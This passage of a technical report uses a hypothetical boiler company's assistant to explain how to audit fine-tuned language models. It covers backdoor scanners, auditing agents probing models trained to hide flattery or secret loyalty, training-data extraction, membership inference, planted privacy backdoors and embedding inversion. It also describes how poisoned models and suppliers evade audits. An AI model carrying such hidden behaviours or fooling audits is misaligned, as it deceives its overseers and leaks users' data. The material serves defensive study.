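4. Keep the ten best candidates and check whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

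The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It didn't need the exact trigger, because fragments often worked. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An auditor can't rely on an inexact trigger, though, since the Llama model that Souly and colleagues poisoned usually refused when they used a similar phrase.

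The scanner is mainly for fixed triggers. When Sun and colleagues ran it on 18 of their task-poisoned models, it flagged none of them, and it caught only two of four models with an ordinary trigger. However, the text it extracted from each of the 18 contained fragments of the planted content. The company should therefore read the extracted text, where an unknown firm's name might stand out even if the scanner finds no trigger.

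### Pools of clean and poisoned models

An auditor can also train clean and poisoned models and check which group a suspect model resembles. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) imagined a consumer protection agency that secretly orders a model from a training service. The agency trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned models on the same data with the same settings. It then measures how much the suspect model's responses to a set of test inputs differ from those of each clean model, and takes the median of these distances. The agency calls the suspect model poisoned if the median is above the threshold that best separates the clean and poisoned models it trained.

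Berta and colleagues report results as Youden's J, which is the share of poisoned models caught plus the share of clean models passed, minus 1. It ranges from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect sorting. Several versions of the test scored 1. On a more varied set of 50 models, some of which the researchers had trained to resemble clean ones, the best score was 0.72, with about 43 models classified correctly. That test used a pool of 180 models, but pools of 28 still averaged 0.68.

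All of these models were image classifiers, and building a pool takes about 100 times as much computation as training one model. The boiler company could train a pool of small adapters, but it would have difficulty finding clean data because it doesn't trust all its tickets. It could again use older tickets from trusted staff, but then the pool's training data would also differ from the assistant's in what customers were asking about.

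Sun and colleagues found a related problem with language models. When they used clean fine-tuned models as an extra reference, the poisoned task ranked in the top three in all 108 Llama models. But in three comparisons, one version of this measurement also ranked the task first in clean models trained on it, so it was detecting the training task rather than the poisoning.

An auditor can check adapters without using prompts. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, summarised each adapter's weights in 20 numbers and trained a simple classifier on known clean and poisoned adapters. It correctly classified every unseen test adapter in three model families. Screening downloads this way would take little computation, but a classifier trained on known attacks may fail on a new kind. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*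 recommends calibrating weight checks separately for each base model and combining them with test prompts.

### Training a suspect model a little further

If the auditor can name the feared behaviour but not the trigger, a short extra round of fine-tuning may reveal it. Kane and colleagues trained models on open examples of a behaviour while updating only a small part of the weights, usually 3–25%. A model that already has the behaviour in hiding should learn to show it more easily than one that doesn't. They scored this as

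R = behaviour after limited training / behaviour after full training

One of their tests used a Qwen model with 35 billion weights that sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. When 5% of the adapter's weights were trained, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, which an earlier search had not found in the model. The share of weights matters because training too few teaches the model nothing, while training all of them teaches it everything.

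The training examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. Examples on related topics were enough to separate seven altered models from the original, though Kane and colleagues had picked models that showed their behaviour clearly. The boiler company could use replies that recommend an invented repair firm, and compare its assistant with one trained on trusted tickets. Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

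### Auditing agents and interpretability tools

An AI agent can question a model for hours and follow up on odd answers. To measure how well this works, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit it. Their agent investigated each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

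With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second model wrote many varied openings, and the suspect model continued them as plain text without the chat format. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The gain was small for models that had learned from example conversations, which are closer to poisoned tickets, and it largely disappeared when those models had the stronger training against confessing. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so a newer agent might do better.

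Tools that read or alter the suspect model's internal activations helped less. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but one tool meant to make the model more honest lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent ignored or misread useful evidence from some tools, a problem that better tools alone won't fix.

Interpretability research on backdoors has a similar gap between laboratory conditions and those of an audit. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a model's activations into features people can often interpret. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), these features separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports that an attempt without that knowledge worked on toy backdoors but failed in more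 realistic settings.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose the boiler company tests 3,000 randomly chosen customer messages and finds no bad reply. By a standard rule of thumb, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate of bad replies is 3 divided by the number of tests, here 0.1%. At that rate, the assistant could still give about 200 bad replies over the next 200,000 messages. The limit also applies only to messages like those in the sample. A message containing an attacker's secret phrase isn't like them, so the test doesn't show how the assistant would respond to it.

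How much a clean result should reassure the company depends on the attack it has in mind. Say it starts with a 5% suspicion that someone has poisoned the assistant. For a strong attack on a task that is on its list, the figures for Localize-and-Detect suggest that the test misses about 15% of poisoned models and passes about 97% of clean ones. The suspicion after a clean result is then

(0.05 × 0.15) / (0.05 × 0.15 + 0.95 × 0.97) ≈ 0.8%

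If none of the test prompts contains the backdoor's trigger, a poisoned model passes about as often as a clean one, so the estimated probability that the model is poisoned stays at 5%. Running the same test ten more times wouldn't lower it. A different kind of test might, such as the memorisation scanner for a fixed phrase or a search through phrases taken from the tickets.

An auditor who finds no backdoor should therefore also record which tasks, phrases and behaviours the tests covered, what access the auditor had, and how often the same tests catch a backdoor that the auditor has planted in a copy of the assistant. If the tests miss the planted backdoor, a clean result for the real assistant is very weak evidence that it has none.

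## How fine-tuned models leak training records, and how the leak is measured

A model can reveal its training data even if nobody has tampered with either. The cause is *memorisation*, which *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) defines as retaining information tied to specific training examples instead of learning general patterns.

Fine-tuning on the boiler company's tickets would probably produce both generalization and memorization. Thousands of replies explain how to restore a boiler's pressure, so the assistant can learn the steps without storing any one reply. But a customer's mobile number may appear in a single ticket, and nothing else in the archive helps predict its digits, so the assistant can learn them only by storing them in its weights.

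### What makes a model memorise more

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, separate the two kinds of learning by splitting a dataset in half at random and training one model on each half. For every token in the first half, they compute

advantage = log P₁(token) − log P₂(token)

where P₁ is the probability from the model that trained on that half and P₂ the probability from the other model. Suppose that P₁ for the next digit of a phone number is 0.8 and P₂ is 0.1. The advantage is log 8, or about 2.1. For the word "pressure" after "check the", both probabilities might be 0.6. The advantage is then 0, because either half contains enough replies to teach the phrase.

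They applied this measure and three simpler ones to student essays with real personal details, invented job applications, and clinical cases. The models came from the open Pythia family and had 70 million to about 1 billion weights. On all three kinds of text, memorisation was higher with smaller datasets, higher learning rates and more passes through the data.

If a training run processes 600,000 tickets, counting repeats, it uses each ticket three times when there are 200,000 different tickets and 120 times when there are only 5,000. Each use makes the model a little more likely to produce that ticket's exact wording. If someone has pasted one ticket into the archive ten times, the run uses it ten times as often as the others.

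Developers commonly stop training when the error on held-out examples stops falling. In these experiments, stopping then prevented much of the memorisation, which otherwise kept growing until the model had made about ten times as many passes over the data. But early stopping was least effective for rare details. In one test, 20 of 2,000 examples asked for a random number that appeared nowhere in the text, so the model could only memorise the answers. It memorised them far more strongly in this mixture than when it trained on the 20 alone. The other 1,980 examples were easy to learn from, so the held-out error kept falling for several more passes, each of which repeated the 20 answers. A company that watches only its overall error could easily miss this memorisation.

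The effect of model size is less clear. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent pattern when they stopped training at the lowest held-out error. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models revealed more personal data even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning consistently increased the amount in models with fewer than 4 billion weights, but not in those with 8–12 billion.

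### How often a detail has to repeat

The most direct measurement is from November. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained LoRA adapters for four models with 1–2 billion weights. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to 75,000 ordinary training examples, with 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 identical copies of each address or number. Their attacker could only send prompts and read the answers, but knew the text that came just before each address or number in the training data.

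Llama-3.2-1B completed 16% of the secrets that had five copies, 64% of those with ten and 95% of those with twenty. Gemma-2-2B completed 88% of those with ten copies. Gemma-3-1B completed almost none at ten copies and 62% at fifty. Some secrets might have been easier to complete than others, so Noor and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma-2 with the same 50 secrets at every number of copies. It completed none of them with one copy, 36% with five and 90% with ten.

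These rates may overstate how much a support assistant would leak. Almost half of the ordinary examples taught the models to pick out personal details and print them, and the text around each secret was identical in every copy. Each model also made three passes over the training data, so a secret that appeared in ten copies was used thirty times.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* found that frequency predicts memorisation poorly, which seems to contradict the findings above. Both can be right, because in natural data a detail that appears often may also differ from a rare one in length, context or language (extraction rates varied across the seven languages in that study), while Noor and colleagues changed only the number of copies.

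Removing duplicates from the archive is still worthwhile. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* cites earlier work in which deduplication substantially reduced extraction, and other work in which removing identifiers reduced leakage but didn't always eliminate it. However, a duplicate search wouldn't merge twelve different tickets in which one customer gave the same phone number.

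### Canaries and exposure

An extraction test counts only the secrets that the model prints. Canaries can reveal weaker memorisation. If the planted sentence is "my reference number is 482913", the auditor measures how probable the trained model finds that sentence with each possible number, and ranks the numbers from most to least probable. The canary's *exposure* is

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

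With six digits there are a million candidates.

| Rank of the planted number | Exposure | Chance that an unplanted number ranks as high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 19.9 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500,000 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |

One canary with an exposure of 1 therefore means nothing, while several above 10 among fifty canaries would be strong evidence of memorisation.

Scoring a million sentences for every canary takes a lot of computation, so auditors often use a sample. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* that 256 unplanted canaries were enough for a good estimate. But a direct ranking against 256 others can't give an exposure much above 8, so an audit report should state the number of candidates beside the score.

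A secret can have high exposure and still be unlikely to appear in the model's output. The planted number can be the most probable of a million and still have a probability of only 1%. Noor and colleagues checked how well exposure predicted which of their planted secrets the attacker could extract. In random pairs of one extracted and one unextracted secret, the extracted one had the higher exposure about 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A test that was good at recognising training examples in other runs did worse, at 54%. An auditor should therefore run the extraction test as well as measure exposure. *Measuring Privacy Risks*, guidance from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, recommends reporting the share of targeted records that the test extracts and how often each one appeared in the training data. The number of appearances matters because a record that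 leaks after appearing once is a worse sign than one that leaks after appearing fifty times.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference relies on models usually predicting their training examples better than new text. The simplest test flags every record on which the model's error is low. This works badly because some text is easy for any model to predict. For example, a model will have a low error on "Thank you, the heating works again" whether or not that sentence was in its training data.

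Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, describe a better test, which compares the model with others that did or didn't train on the same record. For one ticket, the steps are:

1. Train several *shadow models*, which imitate the real one, on different samples of similar data. Include the ticket in about half of the samples.
2. Record each shadow model's error on the ticket, and fit one bell curve to the errors of the models that trained on it and another to the rest.
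3. Measure the real model's error on the ticket, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.
4. Report the ticket as a training record if this *likelihood ratio* is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose the shadow models that trained on the ticket have an average error of 2.0, the others average 3.0, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the real model's error is 1.8, the ratio is e^2.8, or about 16, so this error is about 16 times as likely if the ticket was in the training data than if it wasn't. For the thank-you message, the two curves would nearly coincide and the ratio would stay close to 1.

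The auditor has to choose the test's threshold, and a strict one is more informative. The *true-positive rate*, or recall, is the share of training records that the test reports, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of records outside the dataset that it reports. If 10,000 customers had tickets in the dataset and another 10,000 didn't, a test with a true-positive rate of 2.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would report 270 of the first group and 10 of the second. Its overall accuracy would be 51.3%, close to chance, but 96% of the customers it reported would be in the dataset. If the dataset covers only customers who couldn't pay, the test would reveal this about 270 people, which is a serious leak for them.

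GovTech Singapore therefore suggests measuring the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Averages can hide harm to particular people. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite an audit of medical imaging models in which the attack barely beat chance overall but identified some patients almost perfectly, and those patients were disproportionately from under-represented groups.

A test this strict needs many records known to be outside the dataset. Fifty unplanted canaries are too few to distinguish a 0.1% false-positive rate from a 1% rate, since either would most likely produce no false alarms. With 10,000 records, a 0.1% rate would produce about ten false alarms, enough for a rough estimate.

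### Base models altered to leak

The publisher of a base model can increase the leak. Two research teams demonstrated this in 2024.

Wen and colleagues altered a base language model so that membership inference would work better after someone else had fine-tuned it. Their attacker had a list of records and wanted to know which ones the victim would fine-tune on. The attacker first trained the model to memorise every record on the list. Fine-tuning then reinforced the records in the victim's dataset, while the model partly forgot the others, which widened the difference the attacker measured between the two groups.

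The main tests used GPT-Neo-125M, a small model, with personal details planted ten times each in a collection of Wikipedia articles. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the true-positive rate rose from 5% with the original base model to 87% with the altered one. With LoRA, it rose from 2% to 33%. The attacker only needed to query the fine-tuned model and receive token probabilities. When the interface gave just the five most likely tokens, the true-positive rate was still 45%. The altered model's error on ordinary text was no higher than the original's, so the victim would have had no obvious warning.

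Feng and Tramèr (2024), in a paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, recovered the training examples themselves. They edited a base model's weights to create "data traps", which stay inactive on most inputs. When a training example activates a trap, the normal weight update writes a copy of the example into the trap's weights. The same update also switches the trap off, so that later training can't overwrite the copy. The attacker reads out the copy after training.

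The attack recovered dozens of training examples from image and text classifiers, including nearly perfect copies of questions used to fine-tune BERT, an older language model. But the attacker needed the fine-tuned model's weights. When Feng and Tramèr could only query the model, they could tell with certainty whether a chosen record was in the training data, but could reconstruct inputs only from simple networks. They also assumed that the victim would train all the weights, which many companies no longer do. Some of their altered models failed during fine-tuning.

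Later attacks removed several of these limits. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained base models with 3 to 32 billion weights to repeat prompts from their training data when given a secret instruction. The models still did this after the victim fine-tuned them, and they repeated the victim's prompts. By chatting with a fine-tuned model, the attacker recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 prompts word for word, or up to 94.9% if the attacker knew the prompts' opening words.

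Zhang and colleagues trace the attack to a default setting in several popular training programs that trains the model to predict the prompt as well as the reply. The boiler company should check this setting, because customers put most of their personal details in their messages. Training on the replies alone should weaken the attack, but it wouldn't protect a phone number that staff repeated in a reply.

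The company could also ask its fine-tuned assistant to repeat messages from its training data. In one experiment, a request that merely resembled the attacker's secret instruction extracted 27% of the training prompts from an altered model, compared with 5% from an unaltered one. The same request extracted only 6% when the attacker had used a meaningless phrase as the instruction, so an attacker who expects this test can evade it.

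Tampered software can also leak secrets. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, found that malicious code in a downloaded model folder could make a model memorise passwords and similar secrets. An attacker then recovered more than 98% of them through ordinary queries. This is another reason to check a model's origin and ban custom code. *TriShield* (2026) proposes inspecting a received adapter for near-identical rows of weights, which are a sign of one known kind of data trap, though other kinds may not leave this sign.

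An untrustworthy supplier can also deceive the audit. Most membership tests and exposure scores use only the probabilities a model assigns to the record's own words. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, built a model that printed a hidden text word for word in response to one reserved prompt, while the standard audits found nothing. The attack required control over the training run, so a customer who files false tickets couldn't carry it out.

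### Differential privacy and its audit

All the tests so far look for leaks that a particular attack can find. *Differential privacy* instead limits what any attack can learn from the presence of one record. It is a property of the training procedure, not of a single finished model. In the definition that Marek and colleagues give, a procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

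Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much the record can change the result, and smaller values give stronger privacy. Delta (δ) allows a small probability, such as 1 in 100,000, that this limit fails.

The bound on membership inference follows directly. Let D contain the head teacher's ticket and D′ not, and let S be all the models on which the attacker's test would answer "this ticket was in the data". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate, and the one on the right is the false-positive rate:

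true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

An auditor can use this in reverse. Take the test with 2.7% true positives at 0.1% false positives, and ignore δ and sampling error. Then

0.027 ≤ e^ε × 0.001

so e^ε is at least 27, and ε is at least ln 27, or about 3.3. If a supplier had promised an ε of 2, the true-positive rate could have been at most 0.74%. The promise would be false, perhaps because of a bug in the training program.

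An audit can disprove a claimed ε but can't confirm it. If the test finds only enough leakage for an ε of 0.5, a better test might find more. Sampling error also makes the bound less certain. If the 0.1% came from one false alarm among 1,000 records, the real rate could plausibly be almost 0.5%, and the bound would fall from 3.3 to about 1.7 even if the 2.7% were exact.

The next table gives the limits for several values of ε, again ignoring δ. The last column applies the same reasoning to a random four-digit code, which an attacker would otherwise have a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing in one try.

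| ε | e^ε | Highest true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | Highest chance of extracting the code in one try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.03% |
| 3.3 | 27 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 148 | 15% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | Almost 100% | 30% |

An ε of 8, which researchers often use for language models, thus promises very little on paper.

### What private training does in practice

The usual method for limiting this leak, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient to a maximum size during training so that no single example can move the weights far. It then adds random noise to the combined gradient before updating the weights, to hide what each example still contributes.

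Noor and colleagues tested clipping with and without noise. Clipping alone delayed the leak in some models but didn't stop it. The attacker extracted almost no secrets from Llama with ten copies of each, but extracted all of them with fifty. In Gemma-3, clipping raised the share of secrets extracted at fifty copies from 62% to 83%. With noise added for an ε of 5, the attacker extracted none of the 800 secrets in any of the 12 training runs, even with ten random attempts per secret.

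That is far better than the formal limit for an ε of 5, and the usual explanation is that the limit is calculated for an attacker much stronger than a real one. But when Feng and Tramèr planted a backdoor in an image classifier before DP-SGD training, an attacker who could only query the finished model learned almost as much as the guarantee allowed. A company that relies on a large ε therefore needs a base model it can trust.

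The measured leak also depends on the strength of the auditor's test. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1B on two datasets unlike its pretraining data, using four methods. Without differential privacy, a membership test with a shadow model ranked a random training record above a random outside record 98% of the time. With differential privacy at an ε of 8, this fell to 73%. A weaker test, which used the base model instead of a shadow model, scored 51% on the same private models, so an auditor who ran only that test would have seen no leak. LoRA leaked less than training all the weights. The leak was also generally larger when the fine-tuning data resembled the base model's pretraining data, even if the two had no texts in common.

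Noise makes the model perform worse on its task. On a language test with three possible answers, Noor and colleagues found that Llama scored 81% with clipping alone and 47% at an ε of 5, while Gemma-2 fell from 86% to 74%. Li, Zhou and colleagues stopped their attack completely at an ε of 4, but the model lost more than half of what it had gained on the task from fine-tuning. They add that malicious model code could switch the protection off.

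Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a defence that uses their two-model comparison during training. Whenever the model's advantage on a token exceeds a threshold, a penalty weakens or reverses the training on that token. Nobody has to mark which tokens are personal, because the comparison identifies items such as phone numbers. In their tests, which included a Llama model with 8 billion weights, this removed most of the memorisation with little loss of quality, while differential privacy removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning. But the defence is not guaranteed to work against untried attacks, and the finished model has trained on only half of the data. It might be a reasonable choice for the boiler company, provided that an auditor then runs extraction tests on the finished model.

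### What the guarantee leaves uncovered

Differential privacy usually protects a single record, but a person can have many. If a customer has filed twelve tickets and the guarantee for each has an ε of 1, the standard rule gives an ε of 12 for all twelve together. That means the tickets could make a given output up to e^12, or about 163,000, times as likely. Che and colleagues prove that this rule is somewhat too pessimistic. At an ε of 1, one record can raise the probability of printing a given phone number by at most 0.46. This limit rises with each copy of the record, but more slowly than the standard rule implies. For two copies, their exact formula gives 0.63, while the standard rule gives 0.76.

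The company could treat all of a customer's tickets as one record, and clip and add noise per customer instead of per ticket. This needs more noise for the same ε. It also doesn't cover a customer's details in other people's tickets, such as a tenant's phone number that a landlord includes every time the boiler fails.

Che and colleagues show that the differential privacy guarantee limits extraction only if the attacker would have been unlikely to guess the secret without the model. At an ε of 5, a random four-digit code is fairly safe, but if one customer in twenty has a certain illness, the upper limit on an attacker's chance of confirming that a customer has it is above 99%.

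Differential privacy also doesn't cover what a model learns about someone from other people's records. If many tickets from one housing estate mention unpaid bills, the assistant may suggest that a new customer from the estate is in debt. Differential privacy permits this because the assistant could make the same suggestion even if that customer's own tickets had never been in the dataset.

A privacy guarantee for one stage of training doesn't extend to the next. Google pretrained VaultGemma-1B with differential privacy, which protects the texts in its pretraining data. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it without differential privacy, their attacker still extracted 46% of the secrets that had fifty copies. Similarly, private fine-tuning doesn't protect the tickets and embeddings in the company's vector database.

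## Recovering text and personal details from embeddings

Someone who copies the boiler company's vector database gets 200,000 lists of numbers, and often the tickets' text as well. Some companies therefore keep the text themselves and send only the embeddings to an outside hosting firm, assuming that nobody can turn the numbers back into words. That is wrong for short texts, and since 2023 researchers have steadily reduced what an attacker needs to recover them.

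### A search for the closest text

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, treated embedding inversion as a search. If e is the stolen embedding and φ the embedding model, the attacker looks for the text x̂ whose own embedding is most similar to e:

x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

The attacker can't try every text, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴⁴ sequences of 32 tokens. But similar texts get similar embeddings, so the attacker can measure how close each guess is. If the stolen ticket is about a water leak, a guess about a dripping boiler will score higher than one about a password, and the attacker can then revise the better guess.

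A simple count shows that an embedding has room for a short text. A list of 768 numbers with 32 bits each holds 24,576 bits. Picking one token out of 32,000 takes at most log₂ 32,000 bits, or about 15, so 32 tokens need at most

32 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 479 bits

This is about a fiftieth of the space. Real sentences need less, since most sequences of tokens are gibberish.

An embedding can have enough room for a text without anyone being able to recover it. An embedding model could fill all 24,576 bits with numbers that depend only on a ticket's topic, and every ticket about leaks would then have the same embedding. Only experiments can show how much of the wording real models keep. Those bits could hold any text of up to 1,642 tokens, but recovery becomes much harder at around 80 tokens, so something other than space must limit the attacker.

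### Guessing, embedding again and correcting

Morris and colleagues called their method Vec2Text. They trained one network to guess a text from its embedding, using five million Wikipedia passages, and a second network to correct such guesses. The attack then has four steps:

1. The first network writes a guess from the stolen embedding.
2. The attacker runs this guess through the embedding model that the victim used.
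3. The second network receives the stolen embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between them and the guess itself. From these it writes a new guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 50 times in the main experiments, and keeps the guesses closest to the stolen embedding.

In one example, the hidden text was a Wikipedia sentence about a German glass artist. The first guess had the artist's full name right but the birth date and birthplace wrong, and its similarity to the target was 0.85. The second had the right year and a similarity of 0.99. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact.

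Recovering text from embeddings became a well-known subject in 2023, when Vec2Text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages from embeddings made with GTR-base, an open embedding model. None of the first guesses was exact. Fifty rounds of correction raised the share of exact matches to 41%, and keeping several candidate guesses in each round raised it to 92%.

The attack needs to embed each guess again to work well. In a separate comparison, a version that skipped this step got 4% of texts exactly right after 50 rounds, compared with 52% for the version that included it. An attacker therefore needs access to the victim's embedding model, but many companies use the same few public models. Collecting training data is also cheap. Morris and colleagues calculated that embedding five million texts of 70 tokens each would have cost $35 at OpenAI's 2023 prices.

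### What later attackers can do without

Vec2Text requires millions of texts with their embeddings, separate training for each embedding model, and queries to that model during the attack. Later methods each remove some of these requirements but are usually less accurate.

In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) removed the separate training. In their method, ZSinvert, an ordinary language model proposes likely next words, and the program keeps the partial texts whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. A small correction model then combines several attempts. They trained this model once, on attempts against one embedding model, and it also improved the results for three others. The reconstructions were less precise than Vec2Text's, with word-overlap scores of 50 to 60 out of 100. Inverting an email took 30 seconds on one GPU.

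*ALGEN* by Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025) needs only a few texts with known embeddings. The attacker first trains a text generator on public sentences, using an embedding model of their own. The remaining task is to convert the victim's embeddings into the form this generator expects. Let V hold the victim's embeddings of the known texts, one per row, and A the attacker's embeddings of the same texts. The attacker wants a matrix W that makes VW as close to A as possible. The least-squares solution is

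W = V⁺A

where V⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of V. Finding W takes a single calculation and no training. The attacker then multiplies each stolen embedding by W and passes the result to the generator.

Chen and colleagues scored the output from 0 to 100 with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. With 1,000 known texts, ALGEN scored about 41 on two OpenAI models, compared with 7 for random embeddings. Thirty known texts were enough for a score above 20. At the boiler company, a customer who had filed thirty tickets would know what the tickets said, and could find the matching embeddings in a stolen database if it also held customer numbers.

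*Zero2Text* by Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) needs neither known texts nor a trained inverter. A language model proposes continuations, and a local embedding model embeds them. The attacker then uses a matrix like ALGEN's, but mapping in the opposite direction, to estimate the embeddings the victim's model would produce. The attacker sends only the most promising candidates to the victim's model, recalculates the matrix from the embeddings it returns, and moves on to the next word. The attack took an average of 2,180 queries per text.

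Zero2Text reached a ROUGE-L of 26 on 200 web passages embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, compared with 14 for ALGEN and about 8 for Vec2Text. The test put the older methods at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues allowed them only 1,000 embeddings from the victim's model, computed from a different kind of text, while Vec2Text was designed for millions of embeddings.

One reconstruction correctly named BACnet, a protocol for controlling heating and other building equipment, and described what it does. It also included a claim that wasn't in the original, that BACnet was the most widely used protocol in the industry. A language model fills gaps with plausible statements, so a fluent reconstruction can contain invented facts.

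*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes a network that starts with a row of blanks and fills all positions in parallel over eight passes, guided by the stolen embedding. The other methods write from left to right, so an early mistake affects everything after it. Xiao's network doesn't query the embedding model during the attack, so the model's provider has no queries to notice, but its training used two million texts embedded with that model.

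Xiao reports that the network got 81.3% of tokens right, or about 26 per text, in 32-token texts embedded with an open Qwen model. This isn't comparable with Vec2Text's 92%, which is the share of whole texts recovered. If the errors were independent, only about 0.1% of texts would be entirely correct (0.813³²). Errors tend to occur together, so the real share is probably higher.

### Translating embeddings from an unknown model

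All these methods require either access to the victim's embedding model or some texts with known embeddings from it. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, vec2vec, that needs neither. It translates embeddings from an unknown model into the embedding space of a known one, where the attacker can use existing tools.

Vec2vec can translate embeddings from one model to another because different models arrange the same meanings in similar ways. It learns the translation from two unrelated collections of embeddings, under three main conditions. The translated embeddings must be indistinguishable, as a group, from real ones in the known model. Translating an embedding to the known model and back must return the original. Texts that were close together before translation must stay close afterwards.

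Jha and colleagues tested translating embeddings among five text models. For question-and-answer texts like those used in training, the correct embedding was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated one in 82% to 100% of cases. For medical records, the range was 1% to 100%, with the best results between closely related models. For one pair of models, 10,000 embeddings from the unknown model were too few for a useful translation, but 50,000 worked almost as well as a million. The boiler company's 200,000 would be enough by that measure. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations.

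An attacker may also be able to identify the embedding model. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) did this for search systems over public documents in *Embedding Inference Attack*. The attacker sends a query and compares the documents returned with those that each candidate model would retrieve, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in either. If two sets of three documents have two in common, the index is 2/4, or 0.5. Any value below 1 rules out that candidate. The attacker needs the documents and a list of candidates that includes the right model, so the method wouldn't work on the company's private tickets. It might work if the company used the same model for a public search of boiler manuals.

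| Method | Texts with known embeddings | Queries during the attack | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vec2Text | About 5 million | Yes, for every correction | For each embedding model |
| ZSinvert | None from the victim's model | Yes | One reusable correction model |
| ALGEN | 1 to 1,000 | None | One reusable generator |
| Zero2Text | None | About 2,180 per text | None |
| Masked diffusion | About 2 million | None | For each embedding model |
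| Vec2vec | None, but tens of thousands of stolen embeddings | None to the victim's model | For each pair of models |

An attacker who can query a public embedding model can use it to embed any number of known texts, so the obstacle in the first column is serious only when the company uses a private model.

### Commercial models in November 2026

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, November 2026) reports the most recent measurements. Elaasar and Lopes trained versions of Vec2Text for two commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and for GTR-base. They tested 800 texts in each of five categories. Each text was 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of "My boiler is leaking and I have no hot water, please send someone today."

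The table gives the share of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces.

| Type of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| The general instructions, paraphrased | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
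| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

With 800 texts, the margin of sampling error for the 47.4% is about 3.5 percentage points. But Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once, and another training run might shift the results by more than that.

The health figure comes from requests that people typed to an AI system, selected by keywords such as "symptom" and "surgery". Many such requests probably begin with the same few words, which makes them easier to guess. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack without the embeddings, so they can't tell how much of the recovered text could have been guessed without them. They also warn against applying the figure to patient records.

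OpenAI's embeddings were the easiest to invert of those in the table. They are also the longest, with 1,536 numbers against 1,024 for Mistral's and 768 for GTR-base, but length may not be the reason because the models differ in many other ways. A fair test of length would compare long and short embeddings from the same model.

### Why the same model can score 92% or 9%

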